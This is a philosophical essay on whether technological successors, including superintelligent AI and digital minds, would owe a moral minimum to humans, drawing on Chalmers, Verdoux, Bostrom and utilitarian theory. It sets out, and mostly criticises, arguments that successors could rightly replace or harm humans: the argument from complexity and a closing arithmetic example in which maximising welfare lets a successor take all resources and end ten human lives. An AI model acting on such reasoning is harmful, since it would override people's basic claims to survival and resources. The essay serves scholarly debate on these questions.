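# Would a Technological Successor Owe a Moral Minimum to Less Advanced Beings?

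## What is a technological successor, and what would a moral minimum toward weaker beings be?

A technological successor is a being or population that owes its existence to technology, far exceeds present humans in mental capacity, and may take over their leading place in the world. Successors could be enhanced people, human minds running on computers, or artificial intelligences designed from scratch. Philosophers disagree about what such beings would owe the humans living alongside them, and the disagreement matters most when both groups need the same things.

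Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suppose that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. At that hypothetical rate, one human's energy supply would keep 120 digital minds running, and the supply of a town of 10,000 people would keep 1.2 million running. Suppose also that these minds are conscious and enjoy their lives, that they want the town's fields and power lines for more hardware, and that the townspeople can neither stop them nor offer them anything in trade. Do the minds owe the town anything? If so, is there a point below which they may not push its people, however many more minds the land would support?

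### Transhumanism and the routes to a successor

Much of the writing about successors comes from transhumanists and their critics. In an FAQ for the World Transhumanist Association, Bostrom (2003) defines transhumanism as a movement whose members think it possible and desirable to improve the human condition fundamentally through applied reason, above all with technologies that end ageing and enhance people's mental and physical capacities. The philosopher Max More, in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, dates the modern philosophy to his own 1990 essay. He regards human nature as one point on an evolutionary pathway and thinks nobody owes it allegiance. That leaves open what happens to people who stay at that point. Bostrom (2003) says transhumanists want a world that respects the choice to remain unenhanced.

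An enhanced person might become a posthuman. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) defines a posthuman as a being with at least one "general central capacity" (healthspan, cognition or emotion) that greatly exceeds anything a current human could reach without new technology. By this definition, someone of ordinary intelligence who is still vigorous at 170 is posthuman, though such a person would hardly change anyone's moral position. The hard questions concern minds that surpass human minds. Bostrom's earlier definition also included wholly synthetic artificial intelligences, but it is clearer to reserve "posthuman" for successors that descend from humans, because descent affects some of the arguments.

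A technological successor could descend from humans in two ways. Enhancement changes a biological human in steps, and Bostrom expects it to combine many of them: genetic engineering, anti-ageing therapies, neural interfaces, and drugs that improve memory. Brain emulation, or uploading, would reproduce the workings of a particular brain in a computer. According to More, many transhumanists expect the person to survive uploading because most of them are functionalists, who think that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. On this view, the same mind might persist if surgeons gradually replaced someone's neurons with synthetic parts that did the same job. An AI that engineers design from scratch has no human original, and its mind might bear little resemblance to a human one. Shulman and Bostrom remark that some digital minds would differ from one another more than a human mind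 differs from a cat's.

Shulman and Bostrom think the route to a successor should not affect how much it counts morally. They adopt a principle from earlier work by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky: if two beings function in the same way and have the same conscious experience, they have the same moral status however they came into existence. The route may still affect how a successor behaves, since an enhanced person has human parents and remembers being weak, while a designed mind may have no such parents or memories.

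Transhumanists set out their hopes for weaker beings in *The Transhumanist Declaration* (1998), by Baily, Sandberg and colleagues. An international group of 22 authors drafted it, and the board of the organisation Humanity+ adopted a revised version in March 2009. Point 7 advocates "the well-being of all sentience", including humans, non-human animals, future artificial intellects and modified life forms. Point 6 asks policy makers to respect individual rights and to care about the interests and dignity of all people.

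This gives moral standing to many kinds of beings, but it contains no rule for deciding the town's case, because the 1.2 million digital minds are sentient too. Readers could cite point 7 in favour of clearing the fields if they took it as a call for the greatest total well-being, or against clearing them if they took it as concern for each sentient being. Point 6 favours the second reading, because a larger gain for others does not normally cancel a right. Even so, the signatories are human and cannot make promises on a successor's behalf.

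### Standing, status and what gives a being either

A being has moral standing if it counts morally in its own right, however little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives a fingernail as an example of something without standing, since nobody needs a reason to cut one off and throw it away. Kant argued that people should avoid cruelty to animals because the habit might make them cruel to other humans. That reason is for the sake of humans, so it gives animals no standing. A successor that spared humans only to avoid becoming cruel itself would be reasoning the same way, and its restraint would last only as long as that concern did.

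Moral status, as distinct from standing, is how much a being counts compared with others, or how strong its protections are, though many philosophers use "status" for both ideas. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021) considers a runaway trolley that will kill one human unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where five sheep are stuck. Most people would think it permissible to divert the trolley, the chapter observes, and some would think it obligatory. They think sheep count for less than humans, though not necessarily for nothing. By the same reasoning, the chapter continues, beings of higher status than humans might think themselves entitled to sacrifice many humans to save one of their own.

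Ordinary adult humans have what philosophers call full moral status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the core of this status is a very strong presumption against killing a being, experimenting on it or making it suffer, even when others would benefit. Some philosophers add strong reasons to aid it and to treat it fairly. Lower status can mean that all these protections weaken or that some no longer apply. For example, there might be a presumption against causing a chicken pain but none against killing it, and a farmer need not worry about fairness when feeding the cows and the hens. So even if humans had lower status than a successor, we would still need to know which protections they would lose and which would only weaken.

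The answer also depends on what confers moral standing or status. One widely held view is that sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, does. Humans would still be sentient after a more intelligent being arrived. But most animals are sentient too, so a human who claims equality with a successor on this basis must also accept equality with cattle. Equality based on sentience also does not guarantee equal treatment. Defenders of equal consideration commonly say that killing an adult human is worse than killing a bird because the human loses more. A successor with a thousand rich years ahead of it could argue, for the same reason, that killing it would be worse than killing a human.

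Kant and many after him set a higher bar: rationality, the capacity to set oneself ends by reasoning about what to do. Others have proposed self-awareness, planning for the future, or the ability to care about things. Philosophers often call a being with such capacities a person. A technological successor would presumably qualify, as do most adult humans. Critics call this ground too narrow because it excludes infants and people with severe cognitive impairments. Another worry is that if reason gives humans a higher moral status than sheep, a being with more of it might have a higher status than humans.

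If full moral status depends on species membership, infants have it too, since a baby is as human as its mother. But it is hard to say why a biological category should matter. The moral philosopher Jeff McMahan imagines a "superchimp" that acquires, perhaps through gene editing, the mind of a ten-year-old child. It seems to deserve the status of a ten-year-old, although it is still a chimpanzee. One could reply that status depends on belonging to a species whose normal members have sophisticated minds. But suppose that superchimps become a separate species, and one of them is born with the mind of an ordinary chimp. On this view, it would have a higher status than an ordinary chimp, although the two differ only in how they are classified. Similarly, if posthumans formed a species and reserved full status for species whose normal members have minds above the ordinary human level, an impaired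 posthuman with an ordinary human mind would have full status by birth, while a human with the same mind would not.

The remaining possible basis for a moral minimum is relationships. Parents owe their children more than they owe strangers, and some philosophers think that humans owe one another special protection as fellow members of a community. The standard objection is that a visiting Martian has no such tie to a human infant, so this account gives it no relationship-based reason not to kill the infant. A designed AI could easily be in the Martian's position. Ties can form across kinds, though, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that people might come to have closer social bonds with digital advisers and assistants than with human strangers on the other side of the world. But ties can also lapse, and the digital minds outside the town may never have met anyone who lives there. A minimum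 that binds every successor therefore cannot depend on acquaintance.

### Two things a "minimum threshold" can mean

Writers who want to protect humans from a successor often appeal to an ambiguous "minimum threshold". The phrase can refer to a status threshold, a level of capacity above which all beings have the same moral status, however far above it they are. If the capacity to reason about one's own life marks that level, a human who has it has the same moral status as a successor with a million times more. A status threshold determines who has full moral status, but not what anyone is owed.

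A treatment floor is a minimum that each protected being must keep or receive, whatever others would gain by going below it. Food, bodily safety and somewhere to live are obvious candidates. If a floor protects the people of a town, they keep that minimum even if the successor could support a billion more minds by taking it.

A view can include a status threshold without a treatment floor. The utilitarian Peter Singer gives all sentient beings equal status. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* explains that this equality means counting their comparable interests equally in a calculation that aims at the greatest total satisfaction. Each townsperson's interest in living counts fully, but those interests may still be outweighed. This can also happen without a utilitarian premise. Shulman and Bostrom consider a basic income that a state pays equally to humans and to digital minds,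 which can multiply very fast. As the digital minds multiplied, the equal payment would fall below what a human needs to survive, even though nobody had treated the humans as inferiors.

The reverse combination is just as coherent. Someone could rank minds on a scale with no top, placing a successor above a human roughly as a human is above a sheep, and still hold that nobody may ever starve or torment a sentient creature for gain. On this view, the successor would get the last place in a lifeboat, but the town would keep its fields. Laws against cruelty to animals are somewhat similar, since people can support them without believing that a hen is a farmer's equal.

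For the townspeople, then, the floor is more urgent than equal status, since proof that they are the successor's equals would not by itself feed them. Full moral status carries a strong presumption against killing, but most philosophers allow that this presumption can give way when the lives of a very large number of others are at stake. Such emergencies are rare among humans. Where software can copy itself by the million, however, every decision about a power station may put a very large number of lives at stake, and the exception could become routine. To protect weaker beings from a successor, a floor has to be firmer than this presumption, or its defenders have to explain why minds that do not yet exist cannot trigger the exception.

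The two moral theories that disagree most here are utilitarianism and the capabilities approach. Utilitarians judge an act by the total welfare it produces, where welfare is how well a being's life goes for that being. They count the same amount of welfare equally, whoever has it. They reach the total by aggregation, adding up gains and losses across beings, so a large enough gain to some can outweigh any loss to others. The capabilities approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed, starts from capabilities, the real opportunities each individual has to do or be something valuable, such as to live in health or to form attachments. In Nussbaum's version, justice requires a minimum level of every central capability for each individual, and one individual's plenty does not make up for another's shortfall.

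### Replacing, harming and refraining

Three questions about successors are easy to confuse: whether it would be good for them to replace humans, whether it would be morally permissible for them to harm humans, and whether they would actually refrain from doing so.

Whether replacement would be good is a question about outcomes. Replacement could happen without harming anyone, for example if each generation freely chose enhancement until no unenhanced human was left. The claim that posthuman lives would be better than human ones also doesn't imply that posthumans have higher moral status. Bostrom illustrates this with two humans, one who dies at 15 after poverty, isolation and painful illness, and one who has 80 joyful years. The second life is better, but both people have the same moral status.

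Whether a successor may harm humans is a question about acts. Someone can believe that a world full of blissful digital minds would be better than the present one, and also that it would be wrong to starve a town to bring it about. A strict utilitarian has trouble holding both beliefs, because for a utilitarian the better outcome makes the act right. Most other moral theorists can easily hold both.

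Whether a successor would refrain from harming humans depends on its motives and the institutions around it. Proving that such harm is wrong would not protect humans from a successor that did not care, and a successor with no duties at all might still leave them alone out of affection or because it had no interest in their land. Shulman and Bostrom treat keeping protections for humans in force, once machines outnumber and outpace them, as a practical problem in its own right. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* more hopefully suggests that beings with better minds might reason better about morality and so be more likely to treat humans as they should. How reassuring this is depends on whether morality allows higher beings to sacrifice lower ones. If it does, a successor that reasoned perfectly and always did what was right could still sacrifice humans.

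## What do Chalmers and Verdoux say about creating beings that surpass us?

David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, and Philippe Verdoux, a pen name of the philosopher Émile P. Torres, published papers within about a year of each other on what might follow if humans created beings more capable than themselves. Chalmers considers how good or bad such a world would be, and for whom. Verdoux asks which course gives intelligent life its best chance of surviving. Neither paper sets out what a successor would owe humans, but Chalmers mentions a view of value that others could use to argue that it owes them very little.

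### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, starts from an argument that the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. A machine that surpassed humans at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Chalmers distinguishes three levels. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

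1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a successful ban. In 2010 Chalmers did not expect human-level AI within thirty years, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

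Chalmers supports the first premise mainly with brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. For the second, he points out that people can usually improve a technology once they have it. The third depends on what he calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that a more intelligent designer can build proportionately more intelligent systems. If each generation were 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence would increase a hundredfold in 49 generations. But if the gains kept halving, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, intelligence would never rise more than about 21% above its starting level.

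Chalmers takes diminishing returns seriously but thinks that small differences in design ability tend to produce large differences in what gets designed. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, counters that the case for a rapid takeoff rests on implausible assumptions about growth. Their dispute affects how soon a successor might arrive but has little effect on what the successor would owe anyone, since a being that took a thousand years to develop could still be as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice.

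### Good for whom?

Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of value that a world with superintelligence might have. Subjective (agent-relative) value is how good the world would be for a particular person and those they care about, and he associates it with self-interest. Objective (agent-neutral) value is how good it is, from a relatively neutral standpoint, that such a world comes to exist, and he associates it with morality.

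Chalmers says that ending disease and poverty would be good and that destroying all sentient life would be bad. He calls the subjugation of humans by machines "at least subjectively bad", which leaves open whether it would also be objectively bad. He writes that the complete replacement of humans by nonhuman systems would plausibly be subjectively bad. But someone who ties the objective value of lives to "intelligence and complexity" could argue that it would be objectively good.

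Chalmers reports this case without endorsing it. He neither claims nor argues that the value of a life depends on intelligence and complexity. He says before discussing these outcomes that he will not try to settle whether an intelligence explosion would be good or bad, subjectively or objectively, and afterwards he again declines to resolve such difficult questions.

Chalmers is just as noncommittal when he compares two ways of reaching AI+. Humans could enhance and emulate themselves, or they could create what he calls an objectively better species. He sees much to be said for enhancement and emulation on grounds of human self-interest, because the resulting beings would share our basic values and some of us might survive as them. Morally, he thinks one could see the calculus as "going either way", so he does not conclude that humans ought to create the new species even when he supposes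 it would be better.

Chalmers probably could not accept intelligence and complexity as the whole basis of value, because when he discusses uploading, he says that a life without consciousness would have greatly diminished meaning and value. In his main argument he measures intelligence purely by behaviour, so a system could qualify as AI++ without feeling anything. Anyone who shares his view of consciousness would have to add that the successors must be conscious, or else replacement might fill the world with brilliant machines whose lives were worth very little. Chalmers thinks that machines organised in the right way would be conscious, so successors could meet this condition, though not by intelligence alone.

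Chalmers's two kinds of value also don't cover whether successors would wrong humans by replacing them. Philosophers usually treat a prohibition on harming as agent-relative, because it forbids each agent to commit the harm, even where committing it would prevent more harm by others. But the prohibition doesn't depend on the agent's self-interest. Chalmers says value has "at least two" varieties, which allows for such a prohibition, but he does not discuss one in connection with replacement.

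### The place of humans in Chalmers's future

Chalmers sees four possibilities for humans in a world with AI+ or AI++: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He judges them mostly from a self-interested standpoint. Extinction is undesirable, and isolation would cut humans off from progress elsewhere. Living among the machines as inferiors might be unworkable, because the machines would run so much faster, and it would threaten to make human lives far less significant. He allows that inferiority might be more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above everything else. But he much prefers integration, in which humans become superintelligent themselves, probably by gradually replacing their brains with artificial parts.

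Integration removes the problem of what the strong owe the weak only if everyone joins. Some people would refuse, and others might never get the chance. They would be in the position Chalmers calls inferiority, and he says little about how the integrated should treat them.

Chalmers recommends, on prudential grounds, that humans try to make AIs value human survival and well-being. He does not expect humans to survive in the long run under a machine that valued scientific progress but was neutral about humans. He thinks human survival would be "at best unclear" even under a machine that valued human existence, if it did so only because it valued all conscious or intelligent life. Such a machine would care about all sentient beings, as the Transhumanist Declaration advocates, but it might still clear the fields of the town of 10,000 to make room for more digital minds.

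Chalmers also doubts that the law would help much. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that it matters more for AIs to obey the law than to share human values. Chalmers answers that a much more powerful system with different values would have little incentive to obey our laws, and that its own laws might protect us no better than ours protect ants. (He considers Kant's idea that a fully rational being would also be moral, but leans towards Hume's view that intelligence is compatible with any values.)

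Two years later, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his article. He did not return to objective value or to the case for replacement. The closest he came was another exchange with Hanson, who had compared conflict between humans and machines to conflict between generations, which people manage with contracts and other institutions. Chalmers replied that the old and the young are much closer in power than humans and machines would be, and that humans might have nothing to offer that would give machines a reason to keep an agreement. He pointed to what has happened when invading societies met indigenous ones. That history is a reason to worry about how successors would behave, but it also suggests that a people can be wronged even if it has nothing to trade.

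### Verdoux's "rational capitulationism"

In *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, Verdoux (2009) defends transhumanism despite expecting the future to be grim. Verdoux rejects most transhumanists' view that history is a record of improvement and that technology will continue it.

Verdoux's case against progress is partly historical. Drawing on the anthropologist Mark Cohen, he argues that human health declined after the invention of agriculture and did not recover until the twentieth century, and then mainly for the affluent. He also argues that people credit technology for solving problems it caused. For example, he says that if engineers one day build microscopic robots to defend us against other microscopic robots, we will have more anxieties but be only about as safe as we are now.

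The other part concerns existential risks, which Bostrom defined as risks that could annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom listed 23 categories, but before 1945 there were only one or two, chiefly asteroids and comets. Verdoux calculates a 12- to 23-fold increase over the century from 1945 to 2045 and infers that the danger is rising too. The count is weak evidence of rising danger, since anyone could double it by dividing each category in two. Verdoux also cites expert forecasts, but they are hard to combine into a trend because they cover different periods. The philosopher John Leslie's 30% chance of extinction covers 500 years, while the astronomer Martin Rees's 50% covers a single century. Verdoux concedes that all such estimates are subjective, and that pessimists may be more likely to write books about extinction.

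The argument for transhumanism then has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Carrying out the transhumanist programme would make self-annihilation more likely.
2. Every alternative that anyone has proposed would almost certainly make it more likely still.
3. So, if we want to keep the increase in risk as small as possible, we ought to carry out the transhumanist programme.

Verdoux calls this position rational capitulationism. It is conditional, and it recommends transhumanism only as the least dangerous of several dangerous courses. In *Rational Capitulationism*, a short essay published the same month, Torres (2009) called the endorsement tentative and allowed that the outcome might even be undesirable in some sense.

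### Does the elimination work?

Everything depends on the second premise, which Verdoux supports by ruling out three rivals.

Broad relinquishment would mean giving up whole fields such as genetic engineering or nanotechnology. Verdoux follows the philosopher Mark Walker in arguing that this would require every country to destroy knowledge and equipment that are already widespread, and that no country would do so without assurances that the others would too. A ban would also drive research underground, where amateurs would be more dangerous than professionals in laboratories. This is a reasonable worry about bans, but it does not clearly favour transhumanism. The amateur "biohackers" Verdoux mentions were already at work in 2008 without a ban, and they would presumably continue in a world that encouraged the same technologies.

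The "steady-as-she-goes" option would let people go on re-engineering the world but not themselves. Verdoux associates it with the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, and objects that this ban would also drive work underground and that it does nothing about the dangers of the technologies it permits. But transhumanists want to develop those technologies and modify humans as well, which on the face of it adds risks without removing any. Transhumanism would be safer only if modified humans would handle the dangers better than unmodified ones, or if an unenforceable ban on enhancement would itself be very dangerous.

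Anarcho-primitivists would abandon civilisation and return to hunting and gathering. Verdoux treats them more respectfully than most transhumanists do, but rejects their plan because the Earth could not feed its present population that way and the transition would cause enormous suffering. These are excellent reasons to reject primitivism, but they do not show that it would make self-annihilation more likely, as the second premise claims. A few million surviving hunter-gatherers would have no engineered pathogens or hostile AIs, though they would also have no defence against an asteroid. Verdoux therefore rejects primitivism by a different standard from the one in the conclusion.

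Verdoux also mentions several options without testing them. Governments could give up only the most dangerous lines of research, as the futurist Ray Kurzweil proposes, or develop defences before the weapons they are meant to stop. They could also combine either policy with limited enhancement. An argument by elimination supports the remaining option only if it rules out every alternative, and Verdoux's argument does not rule out these.

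Much therefore depends on Verdoux's hope for posthumans. Verdoux argues that people fail to guard against the worst risks largely because they lack understanding. Each person knows a shrinking share of what humanity knows, and Verdoux expects drugs, neural implants and tissue grafts to help people think more carefully and deeply. Verdoux asks who could control these technologies better than cognitively enhanced posthumans.

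A better understanding would help to prevent accidents. It would help less against malice, because greater intelligence would also make terrorists more dangerous. In a note, Verdoux quotes Walker's answer that the brightest and most virtuous are the best candidates to lead civilisation, and that these would be posthumans. An extract from Walker's essay in First Things' *Saving Humanity One Chip at a Time* (2009) shows that he did hope to make people more virtuous by altering their biology. But the technologies that Verdoux describes improve thinking, and the paper gives no reason to expect that people who think better would also be kinder.

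According to the magazine The New Atlantis, Walker also had a fallback argument, that posthumans "probably won't have much more capacity for evil than we have", or than we will soon have anyway. This is hard to reconcile with the hope that they would be far better than us at controlling dangerous technologies, since the same abilities would let them misuse those technologies. It is also little comfort to the unenhanced, because humans already have enough capacity for evil to wipe out weaker creatures. Even if posthumans were no more dangerous to the world than we are, they would be much more dangerous to an unenhanced minority living among them.

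### What Verdoux leaves out

Verdoux does not state in the paper any duty of posthumans toward unenhanced people. The standard of success is the survival of intelligent life, and posthumans would count as survivors. Verdoux mentions that they might "take our place on the phylogenetic tree". If they did so by killing the last humans, intelligent life would still have survived, so the outcome could count as a success by that standard.

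Verdoux comes close to the question when discussing Fukuyama, who thinks that people have equal rights because they share a human essence, and fears that enhancement would destroy this basis for equality. In response, Verdoux discusses whether anyone could enforce a ban on enhancement, but does not argue that equal rights rest on something else or that posthumans would still have to respect them. Verdoux then quotes an imaginary exchange in which Kurzweil tells a critic of technology that people who stay biological won't be around for long to influence the debate. Verdoux uses the line to suggest that enhanced people might surpass "normals", but does not ask what would become of the normals.

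Torres, who wrote the paper under the name Verdoux, has since come to see transhumanism very differently. Torres's CV lists the paper with the same journal, volume and page numbers, and the 2009 essay under Torres's name refers to it as "my recent paper". In an interview (Sirius, 2023, *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*), Torres recalled starting as a critic of transhumanism and then becoming "a sort of transhumanist", largely because the technologies seemed inevitable. Torres reasoned that if nobody could stop them, it made sense to join the people developing them and try to steer the result.

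Torres is now a prominent critic of the movement. In articles for the news site Truthdig, Torres (2025) attacks powerful figures in Silicon Valley who regard humanity as a transitional species, and a paper from the same year considers how bad it would be if a superintelligence caused our extinction. This change of mind does not refute the earlier argument, but it is a reminder of how much that argument depended on the belief that nobody could hold the technologies back. Such a belief can persuade someone to support a future without thinking it good.

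### The argument from complexity

Verdoux's case for creating posthumans does not require their lives to be worth more than ours. The view that Chalmers mentions does, and it suggests a much more direct threat to a moral minimum. Neither author sets out the full argument, but it would go like this:

1. The more intelligent and complex a being is, the more objective value its life has.
2. A technological successor would be far more intelligent and complex than any human.
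3. So a successor's life would have more objective value than a human's.
4. The world becomes objectively better when more valuable lives replace less valuable ones.
5. So it would be objectively better if successors replaced humans.
6. Anyone may harm others when this makes the world objectively better.
7. So successors may harm humans in order to replace them.

The argument Chalmers reports ends at step 5. He states the first premise as a supposition, and the steps in between are the simplest way to connect it to his conclusion.

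Even this much is open to question, because "complexity" needs a definition. A hurricane is complex, but its existence has no value for its own sake. If complexity means the richness of a conscious life, the first premise is more plausible, but then a vast intelligence with a dull inner life might rank below an ordinary human. Among humans, the premise also implies that a brilliant mathematician's life has more objective value than her less gifted brother's. Torres cautions in the 2009 essay that nothing is advanced in itself, only by some standard of value, so anyone who uses a word such as "advanced" should say which standard they mean and defend it.

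Step 5 also depends on what we compare replacement with. A world of successors might be better than a world of humans, but if human lives have any positive value, a world with the same successors and some humans would be better still. Replacement would be better than coexistence only if the humans prevented something more valuable, for example by using energy or land that could support more valuable lives. This is true of the town, but it need not be true everywhere.

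The largest gap is between steps 5 and 7, which go from comparing the value of two lives ("more valuable") to what one being may do to another ("permitted to harm"). Suppose the mathematician and her brother are trapped in a burning house. Someone who accepts the first premise might think that a firefighter who can save only one of them should save her. But it wouldn't follow that she may push him off the ladder to get out faster, let alone take his house because she would make better use of it.

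Step 6 is meant to close this gap, but it is a substantial moral claim. Utilitarians accept a very similar claim, since they judge how good a world is by its welfare. Many other people would accept every earlier step but reject this one. A defender of the argument could instead say that beings with more valuable lives have higher moral status, which entitles them to sacrifice beings with lower status. But this would need a separate argument. Bostrom's comparison of the person who dies at 15 with the one who lives 80 joyful years shows that having a better life does not give someone higher moral status.

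Chalmers and Verdoux both say things that are hard to reconcile with step 6. Chalmers proposes that humans test early AIs inside a simulated world. If the AIs turn out to be undesirable, he says, switching off the simulation may be out of the question, because it would be "a form of genocide" if they were conscious. He would slow them down instead. The only feature he mentions as a reason to protect them is consciousness, which humans would share. Someone who accepts the first premise could still say that the AIs are protected by their intelligence, since they might be at least as intelligent as humans.

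Verdoux's example is closer to the town's predicament. Ted Kaczynski, whose 1995 manifesto called for the overthrow of industrial society, argued on utilitarian grounds that a collapse would cause less suffering than it prevented. Verdoux does not dispute this calculation, but rejects the plan because deliberately causing so much suffering is "too morally repugnant", whatever the eventual gain. Posthumans who could secure a better future by sacrificing the unenhanced would face a similar choice, and Verdoux never asks whether they would also be obliged to refuse.

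## Would utilitarian reasoning let a successor harm simpler beings?

Utilitarians accept something close to step 6 of the argument from complexity, but they usually reject the argument's first premise because they do not think intelligence or complexity makes a life more valuable in itself. A utilitarian successor would need a different reason to clear the town's fields, and it might well have one.

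### Equal interests and unequal stakes

In *A Utilitarian View* (1789), Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, asked why the law protected humans from tormentors but abandoned other animals to them. He thought that having more legs or hairier skin couldn't justify the difference. Nor could a lack of reason or speech, since a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old baby. He concluded that the question to ask is "Can they suffer?" He thought the law neglected animals because it had grown out of mutual fear, and animals had no way to make themselves feared. Humans would be in the same position under a successor that had nothing to fear from them.

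Singer's rule of counting comparable interests equally is known as the principle of equal consideration of interests. If a human and a successor each face an equally bad hour of pain, the two hours count equally, however much better the successor is at mathematics. (Some philosophers would multiply the successor's interests by a higher moral status, and Shulman and Bostrom call a being with superhuman status a "super-patient", but equal consideration has no such multiplier.)

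Equal weight doesn't guarantee equal influence on the result. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, sets out the utilitarian's arithmetic as a table. Each row is a policy, each column is an individual, and each entry is that individual's welfare under that policy. The utilitarian chooses the policy whose row has the highest sum. Each column counts once, but if the entries in one column are generally larger than the rest, that individual's welfare will determine most of the outcomes.

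Nozick was explaining how animals could count equally and still be outweighed by humans. Singer, too, accepts that the mental capacities of normal adult humans sometimes make them suffer more than animals would. The same might be true of a successor compared with humans. If it foresaw a loss in more detail, or felt it more intensely, the loss would be worse for it, and equal consideration would favour preventing that loss first. But greater mental capacities can also reduce suffering. A human patient knows that an injection will be over in a second, while a frightened dog does not, and a successor might likewise be calm about things that terrify us.

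Bentham thought it permissible to kill animals for food, partly because they have no "long-protracted anticipations" of future misery and partly because they are "never the worse for being dead". The first reason would not apply to humans, who do anticipate death, unless the successor killed them without warning. The second reason, if sound, would apply to humans too. Later utilitarians usually reject it and count the happiness that a death prevents as a loss. This view protects humans, but it gives more protection to a longer-lived successor.

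### From the utility monster to the super-beneficiary

Nozick's best-known objection to utilitarianism takes these unequal stakes to an extreme by imagining "utility monsters", which gain enormously more from any sacrifice of others than the others lose. Maximizing total welfare seems to require sacrificing everyone else to the monster, which Nozick thinks is plainly unacceptable. He calls humans "utility devourers" with respect to animals if they always gain more from sacrificing an animal than the animal loses. In that case, even a rule that applied utilitarianism only to animals would let humans sacrifice them almost every time.

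One reply is that no being could be a utility monster. Chappell, in *Negative Utility Monsters*, reports Derek Parfit's doubt that a single life could be good enough to outweigh everyone else's, and adds an argument for a limit on how good a life can be. If someone could choose between fifty more good years for certain and a coin toss between a hundred more and instant death, taking the bet would seem irrational. This suggests that a hundred good years are worth less than twice as much as fifty. Chappell's explanation is that a normal lifespan is long enough for the projects that matter most to a person, so further years are only a minor bonus. This may be true of humans, but a successor could have projects that take a thousand years.

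A limit on how good one life can be does not limit how many lives there are. Shulman and Bostrom point out that Parfit found it hard to imagine a life a million times better than the best human life, but not hard to imagine a million more lives. On Chappell's reading, people recoil from Nozick's monster because one individual's interests override everybody else's. But once a successor has copied itself a million times, the successors outnumber the humans, so anyone who recoils for that reason should side with the successors. People can still object that it is wrong to kill the townspeople or take their land, but that objection would apply to sacrificing anybody for a crowd, whether or not monsters are involved.

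Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiaries" for beings that get far more welfare than a human does from the same resource. They avoid the word "monster" because it is insulting to beings that might simply have very good lives. They list nine ways in which digital minds could be super-beneficiaries.

Two of the nine concern how many digital minds could exist. Software is easy to copy, so a digital population could grow as much in months as a human one does in centuries, until it ran out of hardware. Each mind would also take fewer resources to sustain than a human, because it would need no food, housing or medicine. The figure of 120 digital minds for one human's energy supply illustrates this second advantage.

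A third way is to run a mind faster, which needs no new individuals. Computer chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom expect that, at first, doubling the hardware would roughly double the speed. Even a rich human can't buy extra years of life at anything like that rate.

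Designed minds could also feel more pleasure than humans do, for two reasons. Humans did not evolve to be happy, and boredom, satiety and habit dampen most of their pleasures. Engineers could leave out these limits. They might also extend the range of pleasure, so that a designed mind could have pleasures as strong as the worst torments. Evolution would have favoured making the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of every descendant it would have had, while no single meal can add nearly as many.

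Other mechanisms depend on different accounts of welfare. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, engineers could build a mind whose only desire is easy to satisfy, such as a desire for a certain red button to be pressed at least once. They might also build a mind with superhumanly strong desires, though there is no agreed scale for comparing the strength of desires in different minds. If welfare includes goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, digital minds could have more of these than humans do.

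The last mechanism is the size of the mind, which might not favour the successor. If, as minds get larger, welfare rises faster than the resources needed to build them, a utilitarian should build a few giant minds. If welfare rises more slowly, a utilitarian should build huge numbers of tiny ones, and a vast superintelligence would have to give way to something like digital insects. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds turned out to be the best. So a utilitarian who takes resources from humans because they are inefficient has no general reason to prefer more complex beings.

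For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. They asked what share of all digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind is created, would belong to minds with more than 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5%, and the most common was zero. Sceptics saw little commercial reason to build such minds, and some doubted that "1,000 times" has any meaning here. But the median respondent also expected the combined welfare capacity of all digital minds to match that of a billion humans within five years of the first one. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important. The survey is weak evidence about dates, but it suggests that large numbers of digital minds would challenge human claims sooner than any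 single mind with an extreme capacity for welfare would.

Utilitarians must also decide which systems to count. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) observes that digital minds might have strong desires but lack many conscious experiences. By Bentham's test, a mind that cannot feel has no claim on the town. A utilitarian who counts satisfied desires as welfare might include it, and could then starve people to satisfy the desires of machines that feel nothing.

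### A hundred units

Maximizing total welfare can easily favor a successor over humans. In a simple example, there are 100 units of a resource such as energy. Ten humans each need 1 unit to have a life worth 10, and more would not help them. One successor gains 20 from every unit it uses.

If the successor takes everything, total welfare is 100 × 20 = 2,000. If it leaves the humans their 10 units, it gets 90 × 20 = 1,800 and they get 10 × 10 = 100, for a total of 1,900. Taking everything ends ten lives, but a utilitarian who simply adds up welfare must choose it because it raises the total by 100, or about 5%.

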